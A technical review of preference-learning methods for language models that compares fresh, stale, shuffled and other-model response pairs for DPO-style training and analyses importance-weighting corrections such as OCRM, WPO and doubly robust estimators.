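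With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting policy grew. At equal divergence the online policies generally did better, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. This happened even though the offline method trained on the gold model's labels, while the online method used labels from the less accurate proxy. The team also tuned the offline method more, trying several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for it but only one setting for the online method.

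To find the cause of online training's advantage, Tang and colleagues saved all 4,000 batches of 32 pairs that the online run had trained on. A second policy trained on these batches in their original order performed like the first, so storing the data did no harm in itself. When they shuffled the same labelled pairs, the result was little better than training on the original fixed dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to matching online training.

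Better responses did not close the gap either. The team used the final online policy to generate both responses in every pair, and the gold model labelled them. A new policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point and stayed far below the policy that had generated its data. Having at least one response in each pair come from the starting policy seemed to matter more. Pairs with one response from the starting policy and one from the online policy at step 800 worked better than pairs with responses from steps 800 and 4,000, although both kinds contrast a weaker policy with a stronger one.

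In a run of 4,000 steps, a full shuffle moves the average pair about 1,330 steps away from the policy that generated it, and half of the pairs arrive too early instead of too late. The first batch comes, on average, from policies 2,000 steps later in the run. Stale samples always come from earlier policies, so the shuffled runs measure how much a mismatch in either direction hurts performance. Milder shuffles are closer to what happens in practice, and performance held steady under them, dropping only once the pairs had moved quite far from their original places.

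The proxy judge also became stale during the online runs, agreeing with the gold model less often as the policy moved away from the judge's training pairs. This probably explains part of the decline at high divergence, but fresh responses still outperformed old ones.

### Why a mismatch weakens the training signal

IPO and DPO are *contrastive* losses, which means they raise the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. How much this changes the policy's output depends on how often the policy generates either response.

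Suppose a policy writes responses P and Q 49% of the time each, and U and V 1% of the time each. An update on the pair P and Q doubles the odds of the winner against the loser and leaves their combined probability alone. P rises from 49% to 65%, so one output in six changes for the better. The same update on U and V raises U from 1% to 1.3%, and one output in 300 changes. The two updates lower the loss by the same amount, but the first does about fifty times as much for what users see. (Shared parameters complicate this, because an update on U and V can also affect P and Q, in either direction.)

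Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues also found that the implied rewards of offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while those of online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly, even though the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, this accuracy was only weakly related to the win rate, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found.

If the contrast is responsible, a loss without one should be less sensitive to the order of the data. Tang and colleagues tried such a loss, *Best-of-2*, which trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair. With this loss, training on the shuffled pairs did as well as online training, at least over the range of divergence these runs reached. Imitation directly raises the winner's probability, no matter how rarely the current policy generates it. Training on the original fixed dataset still did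 worse than online training on two of the three tasks, so with this loss the advantage of online training seems to come from which responses it collects.

Larger policies were also less sensitive to order. When the team increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed considerably on two of three tasks. The gap between the fixed dataset and online data narrowed more slowly. These models are all from the T5 family, which is old and small by current standards, so order may matter much less for a modern model than the original result suggests.

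### Older data from the same model

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* tests the reuse of a model's own earlier samples more directly. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two summaries of each post in the TL;DR dataset, a larger reward model labelled them, and DPO trained the policy on the pairs. In one arm, the updated policy wrote new pairs for each of five rounds. In the other, the policy trained for five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the win rate kept rising with new pairs, but with reused pairs it levelled off early and then declined.

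A similar experiment on general chat used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The setup implies that the reused pairs came from the starting model, but the paper does not state this.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| One round of fresh pairs | 39.8% |
| Two rounds of fresh pairs | 43.2% |
| Three rounds of fresh pairs | 45.4% |
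| Three passes over reused pairs | 41.3% |

Assuming the first pass and the first round were equivalent, two more rounds of fresh pairs added 5.6 points, while two more passes over old pairs added 1.4. But the policy that reused pairs scored about 1.5 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and about 1 point higher on the ARC science questions.

Both experiments confound freshness with variety, because the fresh arm trains on several times as many distinct pairs. Repetition alone can harm DPO, as it did in the summarisation experiment of Huang and colleagues. A third arm, with a new set of pairs from the *starting* policy in each round, would separate the two effects, but neither experiment includes one. The shuffled runs of Tang and colleagues do hold the number of distinct pairs constant, but they mix past and future samples.

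Fresh samples also did not prevent a decline caused by the update rule. In the same chat setting, *Coverage Improvement* tested REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward. REBEL measures each round's change from the previous policy instead of from a fixed reference, so after K ideal rounds it is as if the reward had been multiplied by K. With new responses every round, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

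In one small experiment, fixed data beat fresh data. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs of its own responses. On Danish tasks, DPO on a fixed set of these pairs improved the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training amplifies the biases of an external reward model because the policy keeps optimising against its scores. That may be so, but Tang and colleagues also used a judge separate from the policy, and their online runs did better than their offline ones. The number of candidates per prompt in the Danish test also differed, with 64 for the fixed pairs and 16 for the online pairs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the preferred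 responses in the fixed dataset were probably better. Zhang and colleagues call the result only suggestive, as it covers one language and one online method.

### How coverage can improve from round to round

*Coverage Improvement* also gives a theory of why repeated sampling should help. It describes a policy by weights θ on known features of a response, and assumes that some weights θ\* give the ideal policy, which maximises the KL-penalised reward. Let r be the distance between the current weights and θ\*. The coverage C(r) compares how much the features vary among the ideal policy's responses with how much they vary among the responses of a policy at distance r, in the worst case over such policies. If the ideal policy's responses vary in a way that the current policy's hardly do, C is large, and comparing current responses gives little information about the weights that matter.

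Training on n fresh pairs brings the policy to a new distance. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the theory guarantees that

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

where r_k is the distance before round k's update and c is a constant that depends on the features and the strength of the penalty. C(r) is at most e^(2r), so it shrinks quickly as the policy approaches the target. Each round then yields more informative pairs than the one before, even though the method samples from the current policy and makes no special effort to explore.

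For example, suppose c is 1, C(r) equals its upper limit, and the starting distance is 3, with 1,600 pairs per round.

| Round | Distance before the update | Coverage of the sampling policy | Distance after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 1.1 | 0.026 |

If all 4,800 pairs came from the starting policy, the coverage term would stay at 403 and the final distance would be 0.29, eleven times as large. Three passes over the first 1,600 pairs would leave the distance at 0.50, since repetition adds no information. In this model, new pairs from an old policy help, but much less than pairs from the current one.

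The benefit depends on the first batch being large enough. With only 40 pairs per round, the formula gives a distance of 3.2 after the first update, which does not guarantee any progress. If the starting policy is weak and far from the target, the required batch can be enormous. The theory also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the policy class contains the ideal policy. If the labeller is itself a model with faulty preferences, the policy converges on those preferences.

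Samples from outside the current policy can also help give good coverage. *Coverage Improvement* gives a method that reaches the target in two rounds, whatever the starting policy's coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution chosen in advance so that its responses vary in every feature that could matter. The samples in the second half can be any age. But computing such a distribution requires knowing the relevant features, which is unrealistic for a language model.

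### When another model wrote the pairs

Most published comparisons of on-policy and off-policy pairs set a model's own responses against those of other models, and here the results conflict. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using every combination of the two sources. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training. Zephyr, a version of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had only had supervised fine-tuning. The other models' responses came from UltraFeedback, and a small judge called PairRM labelled all the pairs, so the two kinds of data reflect the same preferences. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

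| Source of pairs, round 1 | Source of pairs, round 2 | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Other models | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Other models | Other models | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Other models | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Other models | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

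Llama-3 always gained more from its own pairs. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from other models' pairs as from its own. After that, its own pairs added 12.5 points, while another round of other models' pairs added only 3.0. Phi-2 did slightly better with other models' pairs throughout, but its win rates are so low that the differences mean little.

The paper attributes this to alignment having two stages. A model needs varied examples until it has learned what the judge prefers, and high-quality ones after that. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of which model wrote the data, the researchers also trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama-3. These responses beat UltraFeedback's preferred ones 59% of the time, but the two responses in a pair were more alike. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared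 with 12.7 for the UltraFeedback pairs. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, more than a second round of UltraFeedback but less than the 12.5 from Zephyr's own pairs.

A developer can estimate the stage before training by having the judge compare the model's own responses with the dataset's. The paper recommends using the model's own responses if they win more often. Llama-3's won 62% of the time at the start, Phi-2's won 23%, and Zephyr's share rose from 40% to 66% after training on other models' pairs. Across five models, this test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though six of the 15 involve Phi-2 and Pythia, whose win rates never passed 7%. In the one failure, Zephyr had trained on its own pairs first, and the judge, PairRM, preferred its responses 58% of the time, yet other models' pairs still helped it more. Zephyr's share was only 46%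 when GPT-4 repeated the comparison with a correction for length, so PairRM may have misjudged its responses.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found a similar split. They compared a model's own responses with those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, and in each case paired the best and worst of five by reward score. Pairs from Qwen worked clearly better for a lightly fine-tuned Mistral model. (The paper calls it a base model, but it has had supervised fine-tuning.) For models that already had full post-training, the model's own pairs usually came out ahead:

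| Model | Win rate with Qwen's pairs | Win rate with its own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.7% | 50.4% |

The Mistral and Zephyr results are not fully independent, because both models are supervised fine-tunes of Mistral-7B from the same project. The evidence for using other models' data early in training therefore comes mostly from one model family. Phi-2's very small gains add only weak support. The choice of outside model also matters. When Wang, Li and colleagues replaced Qwen with Athene-70B, Gemma-2-9B's win rate fell to 57.2%, and with Llama-3.3-70B it was 65.9%.

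Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. After joint training in seven languages, EuroLLM improved on the starting model by an average of about 0.4 points with its own pairs and 0.2 with aya's. Its own pairs did better in five languages, and aya's in Danish and Italian. The difference is modest, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a sharp contrast. They conclude that the source of the data matters and its quality does not. But aya-3B has a third as many parameters, so its responses were probably worse as well, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of source from that of quality.

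### Equal quality, different distance

The main proposal in *InCo-DPO* provides a better test. Wang and colleagues had Qwen write the first few tokens of a response and the policy continue from there. They also tried having the policy rewrite a complete Qwen response. Both methods gain quality from the stronger model while keeping the text closer to what the policy would write.

They measure closeness with a *consistency weight*. At each token, they divide the probability that the policy gives to that token by the average probability of the tokens it would sample there itself, and then take the geometric mean over the response. A value near 1 means that the text is typical of the policy. For Gemma-2-9B with ordinary DPO, the results were as follows:

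| Who wrote the responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% |
| Gemma, rewriting Qwen's response | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% |
| Gemma, continuing from Qwen's first tokens | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% |

In the last three rows, the reward is nearly constant and the win rate rises by six points as the text gets closer to the policy. The first and last rows have nearly the same consistency, and between them the win rate rises by 3.5 points with the reward. Closeness and quality both seem to matter, and a few borrowed tokens gained most of the quality while keeping the text almost as close to the policy. Prefixes of two to ten tokens worked best.

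Some of the last row's advantage may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own method but used another paper's recommended settings for the on-policy baseline. They also sampled the continuations at a lower temperature. The comparison between Qwen's responses and Gemma's rewrites, which doesn't involve the continuation method, shows a difference in the same direction, but of only 2.6 points.

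### What each explanation leaves out

High-quality responses can still make poor training data. The pairs from Tang and colleagues' final policy were nearly useless for training despite the quality of their responses. Qwen's responses also scored higher than Gemma's own but produced a worse model. Quality does explain why a weak model's own pairs can be a poor choice, since the better of two bad responses is not much of an example.

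Variety explains Zephyr's first round and probably helps explain why new rounds of pairs beat repeated passes. It can't explain the results of the shuffled runs, which used exactly the same pairs as the online runs. The coverage theory can't explain them either, because it assumes that each update finds the exact minimum of a convex loss, and that minimum doesn't depend on the order of the data. Under that assumption, a learner would do well on the shuffled pairs, since they include the informative ones from late in training. Real training takes a limited number of small steps on a non-convex loss, so the effect of each pair depends on the policy at the time the pair is used.

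Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a contrastive loss lowers the probability of one response in a pair even when both are better than what the model writes now. This could be why a new policy learned so little from the final policy's pairs. But Qwen's responses were far better than those of the lightly tuned Mistral model, and training that model on them still worked better than training it on its own pairs. This effect may reduce the benefit of such data without removing it.

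Closeness to the current policy explains the most. It fits the results of the shuffled runs, the finding that mild shuffling did no harm, the failure of the final policy's pairs, and the ordering in the Gemma table. It doesn't fit the results for Zephyr's first round or the lightly tuned Mistral. Training on data close to the current policy also doesn't guarantee stability. When *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* repeated its experiment with the SLiC loss, Llama-3 reached 28.9% after training on other models' pairs, then fell to 12.7% after a round on its own pairs. The cause is unclear, and nothing similar happened with DPO.

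These exceptions have limited bearing on stale samples, because where other data clearly beat a model's own fresh pairs, the other data came from stronger or more varied models. An earlier version of the policy is normally neither, since it writes the same kinds of response, only worse. Among the comparisons that involve a model's own older samples, only the Danish test favours the old pairs. A developer with an early, weakly trained model may therefore have good reason to download someone else's comparisons, but not to prefer its own old comparisons to new ones.

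## Reweighting old samples to match the current policy

A developer who cannot afford new comparisons can try to correct the old ones with *importance weighting*. This method weights each old comparison by how likely the current policy is to write its two responses, relative to the policy that wrote them. It needs no new labels, only the probabilities of the old responses under both policies.

### The weight of a comparison

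Let π₁ be the behaviour policy, which wrote the data, and π the current policy. The average of any quantity f(y) over the current policy's responses equals a weighted average over the old policy's responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,f(y)=\sum_y \pi_1(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}\,f(y)$$

The importance weight of a response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the current policy is three times as likely to generate a response as the old policy was, each old sample of that response counts three times.

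A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a verdict, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. When the policy changes, only the two responses become more or less likely. The other factors cancel, so the weight of a pair is the product of two response ratios:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

The probability of a person's verdict on a pair of responses cancels out of the importance weight only if people would still judge that pair as they did before. The weights can therefore correct for covariate shift, a change in which pairs the policy tends to produce, but not for a change in people's preferences.

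Gopalan and colleagues' three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, illustrate what weighting can do. Their true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Suppose a restricted reward model scores them as t, −t and 0, with t as its only parameter. The old policy generated them 48%, 4% and 48% of the time, and the current policy generates them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time.

| Pair | Share of the old data | Weight | Share after weighting |
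|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₃ | 46% | 0.17 | 8% |
| a₁ and a₂ | 4% | 6.25 | 24% |
| a₂ and a₃ | 4% | 6.25 | 24% |

(The remaining pairs compare a response with itself and carry no information.) With unlimited data, the unweighted fit gives t = 0.47, which wrongly ranks a₁ first. The weighted fit gives t = −0.63, which correctly ranks a₂ first. It wrongly ranks a₁ below a₃, but the current policy rarely produces that pair.

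Weighting helps here because the reward model is misspecified. With a well-specified one, the weights would mainly add noise.

### Why the weights are fragile

A response's weight is the product of its token ratios, so small changes compound. Suppose training raises the probability of every token in a 100-token response by 5%, for example from 0.40 to 0.42. The response's weight would then be 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and a pair of such responses would have a weight of about 17,300. If the probabilities had fallen by 5% instead, the pair's weight would be about 0.00004.

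A few large weights can dominate a dataset. The *effective sample size* measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 comparisons with equal weights, it is 100. If one comparison has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it is 199²/10,099, or about 3.9, and that one comparison carries about half of the total weight.

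In a simple model where the logarithms of the response ratios are normally distributed, the effective sample size of an old dataset of pairs is a fraction e^(−4D) of its actual size, where D is the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one. For 100,000 pairs, the effective sample size is about 1,800 at 1 nat and barely more than one at 3 nats. Real ratios are not exactly log-normal, but reinforcement learning often moves a policy by tens of nats, where the formula gives a fraction close to zero.

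The weighting identity also requires that the old policy could have produced any sequence the current policy can produce. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models meet this condition because they give every sequence of tokens a positive probability. The weighted estimate is therefore correct when averaged over all the datasets the old policy might have produced, but it can still be wrong on the single dataset a developer has.

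Suppose the old policy produced a certain response once in a billion times and the current policy produces it 10% of the time. A dataset of 100,000 pairs has about a one in 5,000 chance of containing it. A weighted dataset without the response omits a tenth of the current policy's output, while in a dataset that contains it, the response gets a weight of 100 million and outweighs all the others. These errors cancel on average across many datasets, but each dataset is still wrong on its own.

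### Clipping and flattening

Practitioners usually make the weights less extreme. *Clipping* lowers every weight above a cap to the cap. *Flattening* raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1, where η = 1 keeps the original weights and η = 0 makes them all equal. *Relative weights* divide the current policy's probability by a mixture of the old and current probabilities. If the current probability makes up 10% of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10.

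The table applies these methods to the dataset with one weight of 100 and 99 weights of 1.

| Method | Largest weight | Its share of the total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 100 | 50% | 3.9 |
| Clipping at 10, or η = 0.5 | 10 | 9% | 60 |
| Relative weights with a 10% mixture | 9.2 | 8% | 64 |
| η = 0.001 | 1.005 | 1% | 100 |

Clipping importance weights at 10 and taking their square root both reduce a weight of 100 to 10, but clipping leaves a weight of 0.01 unchanged, while the square root raises it to 0.1.

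Each method reduces variance by fitting the model to a distribution somewhere between the old policy's and the current one's, which leaves a bias that more old data cannot remove. In the example with three responses, the original weights give t = −0.63 and their square roots give −0.22. With η = 0.001, the weights are so flat that they add almost no variance but also correct almost none of the bias, and t is 0.47, the same to two decimal places as without weights.

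### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

The most direct use of pair weights is to refit the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues proposed this as off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), to address their argument that an ordinary reward model converges to the wrong parameters. The ideal version would refit the reward model after every policy update, which would cost too much, so the practical one works in stages:

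1. The SFT model π₁ writes pairs of responses, and a judge labels them. The developer trains an ordinary reward model on these pairs.
2. PPO trains the policy against that reward model on 100,000 sampled responses, which gives a new policy π₂.
3. The developer computes each old pair's weight from its probabilities under π₂ and π₁, and trains a new reward model on the weighted pairs.
4. PPO continues from π₂ with the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures distance from π₂ instead of π₁, and training resets the optimiser and the value network, which predicts the average score that PPO subtracts from each reward.

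Further stages repeat the last two steps. No stage adds responses or labels to the comparison data.

With exact weights, the refitted reward model's loss on the current policy's pairs approaches the lowest loss that any parameters could achieve. But the bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest weight, W. One of its two terms is

$$W\,C\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where C is the largest possible loss on a pair, n is the number of pairs and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The summarisation experiments used 278,496 pairs. With δ = 0.05 and W = 1, the term is 0.005C. With W = 17,300, it is 89C, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed C.

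The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses. For summarisation, PPO and the three-stage version of OCRM each trained on 300,000 sampled responses.

| Task and model | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
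| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The largest model used GRPO in place of PPO. Only the first row averages several runs. The standard deviations across its three seeds were 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM, so the improvement of almost 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains on chat are much smaller. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summarisation rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three-stage OCRM.

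Reweighting adds a modest amount of time. On eight A100 GPUs, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO. Computing the weights and refitting took 52 minutes each time.

### What caused the gain

The procedure clearly improved the policies, but the importance weights probably contributed little. All the main language experiments used relative weights with a 10% mixture, then flattened them with η = 0.001. The mixture caps a weight at 10, and flattening reduces 10 to 1.0023. Even without the mixture, flattening would reduce a weight of 17,300 to about 1.01. A pair that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy than under the old one would still have a weight of 0.90. If half the pairs had a weight of 1.01 and the other half 0.90, the effective sample size would be 99.7% of the dataset.

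Ackermann and colleagues suggest that η = 0.001 is close to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in the chat experiments, where each response has 106 tokens. The geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.009 for one response, or 0.005 for a pair, so the weights they used are several times flatter. Their appendix lists the settings but not the actual weights or the effective sample size.

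They did test larger exponents, in single runs of the two-stage method on summarisation:

| Exponent η | Pair weight of 17,300 becomes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.03 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.34 | 72.2% |

PPO scored 64.4% in this comparison. Stronger weighting did not improve the result, although one would expect it to if weighting were responsible for the gain. The sweep also leaves out η = 0, which would refit the reward model to the same pairs with equal weights and keep the rest of the procedure unchanged.

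Another ablation points to the KL penalty. These are also single runs, with Pythia 1B on summarisation:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the optimiser and value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL anchor | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

The *KL anchor* is the policy that the KL penalty measures distance from. Moving it while keeping the first reward model gained 7.9 points over PPO. That leaves 1.1 points for the rest of the two-stage method and 4.2 for the rest of the three-stage method. These differences are not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment.

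A moved anchor lets the policy travel further. At the start of the new stage, the penalty is zero again, however far the policy has already come from the SFT model. If each stage reached the optimum of its objective with the same reward r, the policy after m stages would be proportional to

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{m\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is also the optimum of a single stage with a weaker penalty, β/m. Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β improved PPO, but no value they tried matched the full method. PPO stops well short of the ideal optimum, so several stages can produce a different policy from a single stage with a weaker penalty.

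The argument for OCRM's moved anchor is that the refitted reward model is accurate near the new policy. This depends on the weights having an effect, which there is little reason to expect when they are nearly equal. Moving the anchor also helped with the original reward model, which had not been refitted with these weights. A more likely explanation for the improvement is that the original penalty was too strong for this task. The concurrent method ProRL includes the same step under the name "reference resets".

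Refitting the reward model could help even with equal weights, because a new training run may produce a model with different mistakes, so that the policy can no longer gain from the ones it had learned to exploit. Ensembles of reward models work on the same principle. The unweighted control would show whether this accounts for the last few points.

Refitting after every 100,000 samples gave better final policies than refitting after every 25,000 or 50,000, even though frequent refits keep the weights closer to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value network needs time to recover from each reset. The result is therefore only weak evidence against weighting, but it doesn't support weighting either.

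Only the small simulation with points on a plane used the original weights. The correction worked there, where the ratios stay manageable, but the language experiments used almost none of the correction.

### Weighting the DPO loss

DPO has no reward model to refit, but a developer can multiply each pair's loss by a weight. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derive such a weight in *WPO* (weighted preference optimization) by imagining that the current policy writes endless pairs of responses and the developer keeps only the pairs already labelled in the old dataset. Each old pair would then appear in proportion to π(y_w | x)π(y_l | x), so WPO uses this product as the weight. Unlike an importance weight, it does not divide by the behaviour policy's probabilities.

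Whole-sequence probabilities are far too small and variable to use directly. WPO therefore takes the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities, which removes most of the effect of length. A further problem is that policies are more certain on some prompts than on others, so typical responses to different prompts would get different weights. The default version corrects for this by using the quantity that Wang, Li and colleagues later adopted as their consistency weight:

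$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens, v ranges over the vocabulary, and the sum over v is the average probability of a token sampled at that position. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability of a sampled token is then 0.82, so the first token contributes a factor of 1.10 and the second a factor of 0.12.

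The experiments used UltraFeedback pairs from other models and a mixed dataset of responses from the starting policy and GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations of up to 1.7 points.

| Starting model | Data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | Other models | 20.6% | 24.4% |
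| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Other models | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | Mixed | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mixed | 44.2% | 45.8% |

When Mistral was trained on other models' data, the correction for certainty accounted for 2.4 of the 3.8 points gained. But WPO did worse than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama-3 trained on the mixed data scored 66.7% with WPO and 75.1% with DPO.

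Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's basic weights correct for the shift only if the behaviour policy is uniform, giving every response the same probability. Suppose the behaviour policy produced response P 80% of the time and Q 20%, and the current policy does the same. Every importance weight is then 1. WPO instead weights each response by its probability under the current policy, which multiplies P's share by 0.8 and Q's by 0.2. After rescaling, P makes up 94% of the weighted responses, because its higher probability is counted both in how often it appears in the data and in its weight.

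The imaginary procedure hides this problem by treating the dataset as a list of distinct pairs. Long responses rarely repeat, so each pair appears only once, but a style that the old policy favoured has more entries. The default version largely avoids the error when the policy has not changed, because long, typical responses all get similar weights. It still cannot detect whether the old policy wrote a given style too often or too rarely.

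Ackermann and colleagues compared WPO with DPO on responses from the starting policy itself and got mixed results. WPO did better in three of the six settings and worse in the other three, which included both chat settings. They used the length-normalised version of WPO and ran most settings only once. The clearest evidence for WPO therefore comes from response pairs that other models wrote, where the samples don't match the policy from the first update.

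Zhou and colleagues also tested weighting by only one response in each pair. Weighting by the losing response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the winning response alone was usually worse than plain DPO. Matching the policy's distribution would require weighting by both responses, so better matching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. WPO may also help by avoiding updates that lower the probability of losing responses the policy rarely generates. Those updates do little to improve the policy's usual output and can move probability to responses outside the data.

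*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the DPO loss by the true pair ratio, with a cap. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a term that acts like a KL penalty, but only when the pairs come from the current policy. Weighting by the ratio restores the penalty. Without the weighting, the term can even push in the opposite direction as the policy moves, as the paper shows with a four-response example.

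In the summarisation experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained for two passes through the data and scored with a gold reward model. Plain DPO with β = 0.01 peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then declined, while the weighted version kept its win rate. The best cap tested on the weights was e, about 2.7, which gave a win rate of around 92%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted policy's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, weighting raised the score only from 5.8% to 6.3%, and χPO scored 6.9%.

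The weights acted largely as automatic early stopping. In the blue-sky example, a policy that raises A's log-probability by 2 and lowers B's by 3 gives the pair a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37. A policy that lowers A's by 5 and B's by 13 gives it a weight of e⁻¹⁸, so the pair has almost no effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with a weak penalty, training settled at a divergence of about 30 nats.

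The average ratio π/π_ref also reportedly fell during training. If the reference policy generated the data, the expected ratio is 1 for any current policy. A lower average therefore suggests that the policy has moved much of its probability to responses missing from the dataset. The weighted loss no longer pushes the policy further, which prevents some damage, but the loss doesn't measure whether those responses are good.

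### Combining weights with a preference model

Importance weights and learned preference models fail in different ways, and a *doubly robust* estimator combines them so that one can correct the other. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use one to estimate how often a response from the current policy would beat a response from the behaviour policy. (They call the behaviour policy the reference policy.) For an old pair y₁ and y₂, the estimate is

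$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_a)\big]+\frac12\big(w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big)\big(Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. Here ĝ(y, y′) is the preference model's estimate of the probability that y beats y′, w is the single-response ratio π/π₁, and Z is 1 if the labeller preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. The first term compares fresh responses with old ones using the preference model. The second measures that model's errors on labelled pairs and gives more weight to errors on responses that the current policy favours.

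The opponent always comes from the behaviour policy, so only one response at a time needs a ratio. This reduces the largest weight from 17,300 to 131 in the example with a token ratio of 1.05.

Suppose the old policy wrote P and Q equally often, the current policy writes P 90% of the time, and people prefer P to Q 70% of the time. The current policy then beats the old one 58% of the time. In the table, the wrong preference model always predicts 50%, and the wrong behaviour probabilities are 75% for P and 25% for Q.

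| Preference model | Behaviour probabilities | First term | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

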